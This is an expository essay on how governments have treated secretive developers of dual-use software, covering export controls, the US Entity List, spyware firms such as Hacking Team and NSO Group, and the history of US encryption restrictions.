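# How governments have reacted to secretive private developers of dual-use software

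## Secrecy, disclosure and the tools governments use

Dual-use software is software with both civilian and military, intelligence or police uses. An encryption program can protect a shopper's card number or a general's orders, and a tool that finds security holes in a company's own network will also find them in other networks. Private firms write much of this software, and individual programmers have written some of the best-known programs. Some of these developers hid what a product could do, who had bought it, or that it existed. Governments have prosecuted developers and cut off their supplies, but they have also bought from them, worked with them in secret or left them alone. Observers disagree about how far secrecy explains these different responses.

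Official definitions of dual use vary in breadth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, describes a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications (*“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The European Union's summary of its rules mentions defence, intelligence and law enforcement (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*). That wider description fits commercial spyware, whose customers are mostly police forces and intelligence services.

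### Secret from whom

Secrecy means hiding what a product can do, who uses it or that it exists. A developer can hide these things from the public, its home government or foreign governments, and it may disclose everything to one of them and nothing to another.

| Developer | Towards the public | Towards its home government | Towards foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware firm selling under an export licence, such as NSO Group of Israel or Hacking Team of Italy | Hides customers and methods | Tells the licensing office enough to get its permits | Shows buyers what the product does, tells other states little |
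| Programmer who puts encryption code online, as happened with the email program PGP in 1991 | Open | Open, but gives no advance notice | Open |
| Cipher-machine maker that works covertly with its own country's intelligence service | Hides the arrangement | Open to the partner agency | Sells to them and hides the weakness |
| AI company that takes a dangerous finding to its government first | Announces the finding, withholds the method | Shares the details | Withholds the method, perhaps with exceptions for allies |

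These audiences have different powers. The home government can arrest the developer or revoke its export licence. A foreign government can usually only refuse to buy, block supplies or close its market. Members of the public can sue, publish and vote, but only on matters they know about.

The AI company in the table practises visible secrecy, meaning that outsiders know it is withholding something but do not know what. A spyware firm that nobody has heard of is just as secretive, but governments cannot react to it until someone exposes its product. They are then responding to both the product and its concealment, which makes it harder to tell how much the secrecy itself influenced their conduct.

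Disclosure to the state, the opposite of secrecy towards a government, means any case in which a developer gives officials information about a product or a finding, whether publicly or privately, by choice or because the law requires it.

### The tools, from a request to an indictment

BIS's milder tools include private letters to companies about foreign customers that worry it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, names four kinds of notice: supplier-list letters, Project Guardian requests, red-flag letters and is-informed letters. Usually the company must then look more closely at the buyer and resolve anything suspicious before shipping. An is-informed letter goes further and imposes a licence requirement.

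A government can use procurement to influence a developer without accusing it of wrongdoing. It can stop buying the developer's software or tell its contractors to stop. The US Department of War designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Purchases can also be an inducement, since a vendor that depends on one ministry's contracts has good reason to do what the ministry wants.

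A reporting duty requires a developer to disclose information but leaves the decision with the state. Under Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter must notify its national authority if it knows that a buyer intends to use an unlisted surveillance product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The authority then decides whether the sale needs a licence. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret knowledge narrowly, as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. However, exporters must take steps to find out about intended misuse, so they cannot avoid the duty by staying ignorant. The United States also used a reporting duty when it relaxed its encryption controls in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption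 Export Controls*, last updated in 2001, exporters had to submit products for a technical review and then report foreign sales of anything with a key longer than 64 bits.

Export licensing requires permission in advance, and it is also one of the main ways governments learn what developers make. An EU applicant must give complete information about the end user, destination and intended use, and keep records for five years. A firm that complies therefore cannot be wholly secret from its home government, even if the public knows little about it.

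A blacklist names specific firms, and the best known in this field is the Entity List, which BIS maintains. Nobody may send a listed party the US goods, software or technology specified in its entry without a licence. The listing therefore restricts a firm's supplies, but this rule does not stop customers from buying from it. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires officials to have reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that a party has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests, which include protecting human rights worldwide. One ground for listing directly concerns secrecy, since it covers firms that refuse an end-use check (an inspection of where exported goods went) or mislead the inspectors.

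A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is on the Entity List. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) procedures, it needs a majority to add a name but unanimity to remove one. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 that would extend the restrictions to companies in which listed parties own half or more, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold through 10 January 2027. BIS may not put a US person on the list, so it must use some other instrument when the developer is American.

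Prosecution is the most forceful tool. The Arms Export Control Act, the US statute on weapons exports, carries stringent criminal and civil penalties, and courts cannot review the government's decision that a product counts as a munition. This ranking by force is only rough, because losing access to American technology can ruin a company that would have survived a fine.

### How export control reaches software

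American law splits exports between two sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technology. Everything on its US Munitions List needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else, including purely civilian goods. Most of those goods can be exported without a licence. BIS puts the ones that need closer control on its Commerce Control List, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on where it is going.

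The difference between the two regimes is considerable for a software company, because the munitions statute does not require officials to ask whether foreigners can already get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department controlled almost all encryption as a munition until late 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, an essay published that year by the trade lawyers Altman and McGlone, explained that the State Department had relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, in these decisions. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so export control was the agency's only effective means of limiting what foreigners used.

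Altman and McGlone warned that an engineer who flies abroad with controlled code on floppy disks in a coat pocket has exported it. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company also exports controlled source code or technology by showing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. For everyone else, treatment under the EAR depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while treatment under the ITAR depends on every citizenship or permanent residency the person has ever held, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*.

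Altman and McGlone noted that export controls exempted information in the public domain but covered virtually everything that companies treated as proprietary. A researcher could therefore escape control by publishing. Encryption software was the exception. The munitions rules of 1996 made no allowance for programs that anyone could find overseas or on the internet, and they treated disclosure to a foreigner as an export, so a programmer could break the law by making an encryption program public.

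Control lists may not cover new products. Catch-all controls address this by tying the licence requirement to the use or the user. According to the National Law Review, US catch-all controls apply even to low-risk, unlisted items if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the items will serve a prohibited purpose such as making chemical weapons. BIS added a control of this type in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre selling large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

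Europe has gone further on surveillance. The EU's control list already covers telecommunications interception systems and intrusion software, and Article 5 adds unlisted products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* counts this among the few areas where the EU controls something that the United States does not. However, when controls depend on knowledge, the authorities rely on what exporters have found out about their own customers, so it is hard to catch sellers who prefer not to know.

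Is-informed letters let the Commerce Department restrict an export before it has written any rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, even if the item is not on a control list. If the notice concerns a risky buyer, officials may give it orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The government does not publish the letters. They often come before public restrictions, as in 2022, when chip companies received some ahead of that October's rule on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Fischer, the lawyer mentioned in the headline, complained that the letters did not treat companies equally. A company without a letter may be free to make a sale that its competitor has lost because of one.

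The letters matter for AI because the control list covers so little of it. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026. An official who wants to restrict a particular model quickly is left with catch-all powers and private notices. Just Security thought such a power was the most likely basis for the June 2026 order that shut all foreign nationals out of two Anthropic models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was lifting the order by 1 July.

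States try to coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body that replaced the Western bloc's Cold War export committee in 1996, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Its members agree on one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies, and each applies them through its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives the number of participating states as 42. They include Russia but not China or Israel. Additions to the lists require consensus. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto blocked several in 2025, after which a growing number of states and the EU adopted the missing controls by themselves. The European Commission expanded the EU's own list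 again in September 2026 by adding certain advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). National authorities still issue the licences under the common EU regulation, and a developer with offices in three countries may well have to give each government a different account of the same product.

### Crackdown, capture and co-optation

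A crackdown is a coercive measure against a developer or its product, such as a prosecution, a blacklisting, a revoked licence or a ban on supply. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. Co-optation occurs when officials gain an informal or covert say over a product or a company's decisions, and the company gets tolerance or business in return.

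In practice, crackdown, capture and co-optation can be told apart by who changed course and why. A case is a crackdown if the law forced a company to stop selling, and capture if a regulator bent a rule to suit the company at the public's expense. It is co-optation if the company quietly altered its product or dropped a customer to please an agency, and benefited from doing so. Many dealings between firms and governments, such as openly advertised contracts, fit none of these categories, and one firm can go through several of them in turn.

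Co-optation is the hardest to prove, because both parties have reason to hide it. IBM had developed a cipher with a 128-bit key by 1971. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the US government asked for proposals for a national encryption standard, IBM talked to the NSA and then reportedly offered a version with a 56-bit key. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break. The NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the cipher had no statistical or mathematical weakness. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the NSA had pressured IBM or given it honest technical advice.

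### Four views of what secrecy does

Four views of the relation between secrecy and state reaction compete, and each has episodes that seem made for it.

- Secrecy provokes crackdowns. Officials take concealment as a sign of guilt, or an exposure embarrasses them into acting, so the developer who hid most suffers most.
- Publication provokes crackdowns. States fear losing control of a capability once anyone can copy it, and they go after the developer who gives it away while the discreet one escapes.
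- Secrecy ends in capture or co-optation. Officials who share a firm's secret acquire an interest in keeping it, and nobody outside can check the bargain.
- Capability, harm and politics decide. Governments respond to what the software can do, whom it has hurt and how its maker stands with the people in power, and secrecy matters little.

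## The view that secrecy provokes crackdowns: commercial surveillance software

The first view is that when a firm hides its customers and what they do with its product, outsiders find out, usually from an infected phone or a leaked file. The exposure embarrasses governments that had tolerated the trade or never looked at it, and they react more harshly, and against more companies, than they would have if the firm had been open with them from the start.

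Commercial spyware provides the best evidence for this view. The product works only if the target does not notice it, and police and intelligence agencies rarely want anyone to know that they have bought it, so vendors conceal almost everything from the public. Researchers have nevertheless exposed several vendors, and the dates of those exposures show what governments did next. It is much harder to check whether governments would have treated vendors differently if they had been open from the start, because none of the large vendors is known to have published its customer list voluntarily, and firms that nobody has exposed do not appear in the record.

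### Hacking Team, 2014 to 2016

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold government agencies a program called Remote Control System, which could infect a phone or computer from a distance, copy its files and record conversations. By early 2014 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists, had traced the program to several governments with poor human rights records. Most of what follows comes from Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* and from the technology news site Motherboard.

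- March 2014: Privacy International, a British campaign group, sent Citizen Lab's evidence to the Italian export authorities and asked for a catch-all control on everything the firm sold abroad.
- October 2014: The Ministry of Economic Development had by now imposed the catch-all because of human rights concerns. The firm needed a separate authorisation for each export.
- Winter of 2014–15: Hacking Team lobbied senior officials and its contacts in the security agencies, warning them that the control could destroy the company.
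- January 2015: EU-wide rules on exporting such products took effect.
- April 2015: The ministry granted the firm a global licence, in practice a blanket permission to export. The firm still had to report its destinations.
- 5 July 2015: Hackers put 400 gigabytes of the firm's emails, contracts and source code online.
- January and February 2016: Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, disappeared in Cairo. His body, found in early February, bore signs of torture.
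- End of March 2016: The ministry revoked the global licence, which had two years left to run.

The catch-all control of 2014 fits the view best. Researchers exposed the customers, and campaigners took the evidence to the ministry, which then restricted the firm's whole export business instead of a single sale. But the restriction lasted only about six months, because the firm had friends in government. In an email of December 2014, its chief executive, David Vincenzetti, described the congratulatory calls he would get from a senior Italian police officer. When The Intercept (2014) published the program's manuals, he replied publicly that there was "little new" in them.

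The leak should have been the decisive test of this view. According to The Intercept (2015), the files confirmed sales to agencies in ten countries, including Sudan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and showed that managers were at times dismissive of human rights concerns. Citizen Lab found that the clients included every country it had previously identified. The embarrassment fell largely on the customers. The head of the Cypriot intelligence service resigned, and lawmakers in Italy and the Czech Republic questioned police and intelligence officials. Privacy International wrote to the Italian ministry again, never got an answer, and concluded that the leak "seemed to have no effect" on the firm's licence.

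Nine months passed between the leak and the revocation. The ministry told Motherboard that it had acted "in light of changed political situations" in one customer country, after consulting the foreign, interior and defence ministries. Many observers took this to mean Egypt after Regeni's murder. Privacy International mentions that theory but says the reason is unknown, and neither it nor Motherboard linked the software to his death. The ministry also said it knew that the firm had exported to Egypt, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and four other countries in 2015. The licence required the firm to report its destinations, so the ministry cannot have learned much about them from the scandal. Although Hacking Team was secretive towards the public, it had been fairly open with the licensing office, which let the sales go ahead.

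The penalty was also modest. Hacking Team could still sell freely within the EU but needed case-by-case approval for 46 other countries, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Its spokesman expected the company to get it. Vincenzetti reminded his staff that they had worked under the same restrictions before and knew the paperwork. An Italian newspaper reported that Milan prosecutors were looking into past exports, all of which the company said were lawful. By then the firm was struggling to survive, but the hackers had probably done it more harm than the ministry had. In 2019, a new owner merged it into another spyware company, Memento Labs.

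### NSO Group and the US blacklist

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that takes over smartphones, often without the owner clicking on anything. Citizen Lab first identified it in 2016, after it was used to target the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for attacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In July 2021 a consortium of newspapers, working with Amnesty International, published the Pegasus Project, a series of reports based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected as of interest.

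The Israeli government knew far more about NSO than the public did. Its defence ministry licenses the firm's exports, and Smalley (2026) reports in *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* that Israeli officials used access to Pegasus as a diplomatic tool. They also pressed NSO to resume its contract with Saudi Arabia, which the firm had paused over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The harshest official response therefore came from a foreign government.

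The US Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) stated that NSO and a smaller Israeli firm, Candiru, had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The restriction covered everything under US export control, and the department would deny licence applications by default. The bureau's accompanying announcement, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), said the tools had also helped authoritarian governments pursue dissidents abroad.

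None of these reasons concerns concealment, and the department did not accuse NSO of misleading inspectors. The same rule placed identical restrictions on NSO, Candiru and the Russian firm Positive Technologies, so it does not show that the department graded its penalties by how secretive a firm was. Candiru was much harder to find than NSO, and its entry lists seven aliases, among them Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and Saito Tech. NSO had spokespeople and had published a transparency report that June, although it did not name its customers. Positive Technologies was a well-known security company that held large public conferences and that the US Treasury had already sanctioned in April for allegedly supporting Russian espionage, as CyberScoop reported.

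Another likely motive was the safety of American officials. In December 2021, a month after the listing, Reuters reported that Apple had warned at least nine State Department employees about attacks on their iPhones. Pegasus had infected the phones, and the employees worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs. The public did not know about the attacks when the Commerce Department issued its rule, but the rule mentioned embassy workers, so some officials may well have known.

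President Biden's Executive Order 14093 of March 2023 went further, forbidding federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Officials said at the time that they knew or suspected that spyware had targeted at least 50 US government personnel in at least ten countries. The order applies to all vendors, including American ones, and lets agencies consider whether a vendor has cancelled risky contracts or helped the United States counter misuse. This view assumes that governments treat candid vendors more gently, and that provision comes closer to such treatment than anything in the Italian case or the 2021 listing.

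NSO's secrecy directly hurt it in court when WhatsApp sued. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable for hacking and sanctioned it for failing to hand over its source code properly. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages the following May. In October 2025 the judge ruled that sum excessive and reduced it to about $4 million, but she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The injunction may hurt NSO more than the damages, since WhatsApp had been a valuable way into people's phones. However, a private company had to bring the case, and it took six years.

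### The Polish charges

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau used Pegasus from 2017, when the Law and Justice party was in power. Prosecutors say the bureau and other agencies monitored 578 people up to 2022, including opposition politicians. After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, its successors investigated. The national prosecutor's office set up a special investigative team in April 2024, according to its statement *Informacja o stanie postępowań dotyczących stosowania systemu Pegasus*. By December 2026, nine people were suspects in three proceedings and 44 had formal status as victims, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026). A parliamentary committee had sent prosecutors eleven further notifications of suspected crimes.

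The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026) lists former heads of the anti-corruption bureau, the internal security agency, military counter-intelligence and the police among the suspects. One of them, Maciej Materka, replied that it had been his duty to give his officers the best tools available. Law and Justice maintains that the agencies used Pegasus only with court approval and against people legitimately suspected of wrongdoing, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). None of these accounts names anyone from NSO as a suspect.

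Yet NSO had kept important things from its Polish customer. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that experts from the internal security agency had found that NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones, and that the anti-corruption bureau lacked the passwords for many administrator accounts. The collected data left Poland through an anonymising network that NSO managed, and the bureau could not check who could read it.

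Prime Minister Donald Tusk, himself one of the people monitored, claimed in December that NSO had "full access" to the material. The prosecutors said only that NSO had the technical means to reach the data, and that they had no evidence it had obtained material from a specific operation. NSO has long denied having any access. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that the company did not respond to requests for comment on Tusk's claim. Amnesty International told Starks that governments must take such denials on trust because nobody audits the systems independently.

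This case only partly supports the view that secrecy provokes crackdowns. Both the officials and the vendor hid things, and a severe reaction followed. But the charges came only after an election had put some of the surveillance targets in power, and they concern how officials acquired and used the product. A state that relied on NSO for spying could not easily punish the company for secrecy without revealing how little its own agency knew about the system it was running.

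### FinFisher and Clearview AI

The German case against FinFisher, a Munich company, comes closest to punishing concealment itself. Researchers linked its FinSpy program to attacks on Bahraini activists in 2012, and hackers published some of its files in 2014. German prosecutors brought no charges over either episode. From 2015, European rules required a licence to sell such software outside the EU. In 2019 four organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the news site Netzpolitik, filed a criminal complaint after researchers found FinSpy on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Investigators searched premises in Germany and Romania in 2020, and the company became insolvent in early 2022. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. Germany's federal police had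 themselves bought a FinFisher product, so the authorities had tolerated spyware itself. The alleged crime was bypassing the office that had to approve the sale, a form of secrecy towards the home government that Hacking Team mostly avoided.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. It was almost unknown to the public until January 2020, when the *New York Times* revealed that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Canadian privacy commissioners called the practice mass surveillance, and Australia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' faces. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. European law requires companies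 to tell people that they hold their data, so Clearview's secrecy was part of the offence, but the larger part was taking the photographs without a legal basis. PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone could use on the open web, also faced proceedings from a German regulator in 2022. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it, and the fines did little to change its business. In the United States, a 2022 settlement stopped it from selling its database to most private companies, but police forces and federal agencies remained customers.

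### Rules that caught other companies

Supporters of this view also claim that once a few secretive firms have caused a scandal, legislators and export officials overreach, writing rules that burden companies and researchers who had nothing to do with it. Their main example is the control on intrusion software that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in December 2013. Journalists and researchers had recently found European surveillance products in Egypt, Libya and Bahrain, and Britain and France proposed new controls.

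The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command this software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled because a traveller with an infected laptop would otherwise have been an exporter.

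Security researchers thought this definition described their own work. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, they often write code that defeats a protection and makes the program do something new. Explaining the method to a foreign colleague, or to the foreign company whose product has the flaw, might count as exporting controlled technology. Published information was exempt, so the rule most burdened researchers who reported a flaw privately to let the manufacturer fix it first.

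BIS proposed the American version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada, and officials would by default have refused licences for products that had or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hundreds of companies, researchers and others sent comments, most of them hostile, and by the end of July BIS had agreed to write a new draft. In 2016 the US government asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

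The dates do not fit well with the claim that exposure provokes crackdowns. Hackers released Hacking Team's files on 5 July 2015, two weeks before the comment period closed. The American public could read a spyware vendor's contracts with repressive governments while BIS was deciding how strict to be, yet BIS retreated. The United States did not introduce its controls until October 2021, two weeks before it listed NSO, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. By then, the controls included a broad exception for legitimate security work.

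Overly broad controls did have some effects. European controls took effect in 2015 without the later exemptions, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest it ran in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. Israel responded more broadly in November 2021, when, according to the Israeli press, its defence ministry cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. This hurt companies that had never appeared in the Pegasus Project, and is probably the best evidence that one firm's scandal can damage a whole industry.

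It is less clear that secrecy caused the bad drafting. Attackers and defenders use similar code, so any definition based on what the software does would have been hard to write, even if every vendor had published its customer list. The American draft was corrected because researchers could read it and object before it became law.

### Whether governments were punishing abuse

A simpler explanation for most of these cases is that governments punished abuse. The Commerce Department listed NSO because of the people its customers had attacked, and Polish prosecutors charged officials over their conduct. An openly run company that sold the same tools to the same customers would have given governments the same reasons to act, so on this account secrecy only delayed their response.

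Supporters of the view can answer that secrecy let the abuse grow, and Hacking Team is their best evidence. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), the firm had sold surveillance systems to Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency since at least 2011, and its leaked emails show that it reviewed independent reports in 2014 and 2015 about attacks on Ethiopian journalists in the United States. Citizen Lab wrote to the firm in August 2014 and again in 2015, and received no reply to either letter. The second, *Open letter to Hacking Team*, asked what licences the firm's exports needed and how many it had requested. The attacks had paused after Citizen Lab's first report in 2014 and then resumed. A firm that had to justify each customer in public might have dropped Ethiopia much sooner.

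That is a good argument for disclosure to the public, but it gives less reason to think that telling the government would have helped. Italy knew about Hacking Team's Egyptian sales in 2015 and allowed them. Israel knew much more about NSO and encouraged one of its most controversial contracts. In both countries, the officials who knew also had reasons to keep the business going.

Governments tended to react most harshly when the victims were close to them. The United States acted while spyware was infecting its diplomats' phones, and Poland acted once people who had been targeted were in office. Italy may have acted because an Italian student was murdered, but that is a guess. Spyware attacks on Ethiopian journalists, Bahraini activists and Egyptian dissidents had been in the news for years without provoking a comparable reaction. The pattern is imperfect, since the US Commerce Department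 also cited attacks on journalists and activists, but the victims' closeness to the government predicts the timing of reactions better than the developer's secrecy does.

NSO says its listing was political. When the decision was announced, the company said its technology supported US interests by preventing terrorism and crime, and the FBI had bought a Pegasus licence for testing. The Commerce Department presented the listing as part of the Biden administration's effort "to put human rights at the center of U.S. foreign policy". *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware* (Capito, Van Grack and Wren, 2021) also described it as part of a wider campaign. Later events suggest that the treatment of spyware companies depends heavily on who is in office. NSO has lobbied to get off the list, and at the end of 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people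 connected with its competitor Intellexa.

A political decision can still rest on good evidence, and years of research had documented the attacks before the department acted. NSO's complaint is a stronger objection to the theory that secrecy provokes crackdowns. If the listing depended on one administration's priorities, NSO might have escaped it under another president while being just as secretive.

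## The view that publication provokes the state: encryption

According to the view that publication provokes crackdowns, officials are alarmed by losing control of a capability, so they pursue developers who give one away and leave discreet developers alone. An export office may still be able to contain a spyware firm's product by revoking its licence, but it can't expect to contain a program that thousands of people have already copied.

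Encryption is the strongest evidence for this view. From the mid-1970s, academics and independent programmers in the United States published encryption methods that the NSA might not be able to break, and for about 25 years the government tried to slow them down. Most of the people it warned, silenced or investigated wanted their work to be public. But the government also restrained inventors who had told it about their work in confidence, and it left some of the most important publishers alone.

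### The NSA and the academics

The NSA first targeted research funding. Altman and McGlone note that in 1975 it tried to stop all federal grants for cryptology research. The National Science Foundation found no law giving the NSA a monopoly on such research and kept funding it, but agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This meant two strangers could write to each other secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and the three offered to mail their paper to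 any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might break the arms export rules by publishing such work or presenting it at an October conference that foreigners would attend. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied telling him to write. MIT stopped posting the paper while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers thought publication was lawful but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since a tenured professor could better withstand a prosecution. He did so, no one was charged, and MIT eventually posted thousands of copies.

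The government had a stronger legal power over inventors who had not yet published. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must issue a secrecy order on an application if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. The inventor can claim compensation, but gets no patent while the order lasts and faces up to two years in prison for revealing the invention. In April 1978 the NSA obtained two such orders. One applied to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and the other to a group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai, who had built a voice scrambler. Both men went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested on grounds of academic freedom. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

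These cases fit the view poorly. A patent application is a private disclosure to the state, and the government could silence Davida and Nicolai only because they had applied before their inventions were widely known. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman distributed their paper first, applied for a patent in December 1977, and received no secrecy order. In 1987 the US Army did obtain an order on an identification method that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had already described at conferences, but the patent office withdrew it within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened. Officials seem to have acted when they thought they could still stop a method from spreading, whether or not its inventor was open about it.

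### The voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, took the unusual step of making his case in a public speech in January 1979. He said unrestricted publication could damage both the agency's ability to read foreign messages and the security of American codes, and suggested that the country might need a new law. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, then set up a study group whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

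In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary review. An author could send the NSA a manuscript on cryptography before publishing it, and the agency could ask the author to change or withhold the paper, explaining why as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author could publish anyway. Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown a need for any restraint.

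Some researchers sent in their papers, and the NSA objected to only a few. Others ignored the scheme, and its use dwindled during the 1980s. Such requests could achieve little once a paper was in circulation. In 1989, for example, Xerox wanted export approval for two fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, so it showed the NSA his paper. The agency objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group. The government took no action against him.

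Congress never passed the law that Inman had suggested. The review, under which disclosure was limited and agreed, may have helped prevent it, since it gave the agency something to show for its campaign and improved its relations with universities. But Congress might well have done nothing even if the universities had refused to cooperate, because a compulsory scheme already faced serious legal doubts. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they made private scientists get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas. In 1980 the State Department announced that it did not intend those rules to interfere with ordinary scientific exchange.

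The arrangement also placed little burden on either side. Authors still decided whether to publish, and the NSA rarely asked them for anything. There was never a case under the arrangement in which the agency badly wanted to suppress a capability and an author badly wanted to release it. When such conflicts arose in the 1990s, they mostly involved programmers and software companies, who had not agreed to any review.

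### Why the government allowed 40-bit keys

Export rules could limit the strength of the encryption products that American companies sold abroad, though they could not stop the exchange of ideas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. Altman and McGlone point out that, contrary to a common belief, these products still needed approval. In 1992 the software industry negotiated quicker handling for two ciphers at that key length.

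A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. In a brute-force search, an attacker tries one key after another until the message becomes readable. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table gives the time needed to try every key at two speeds. On average, the attacker finds the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | At one million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
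|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^16, or 65,536, and going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies it by 2^72, or almost five sextillion. A billion of the faster machines would still need more than 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

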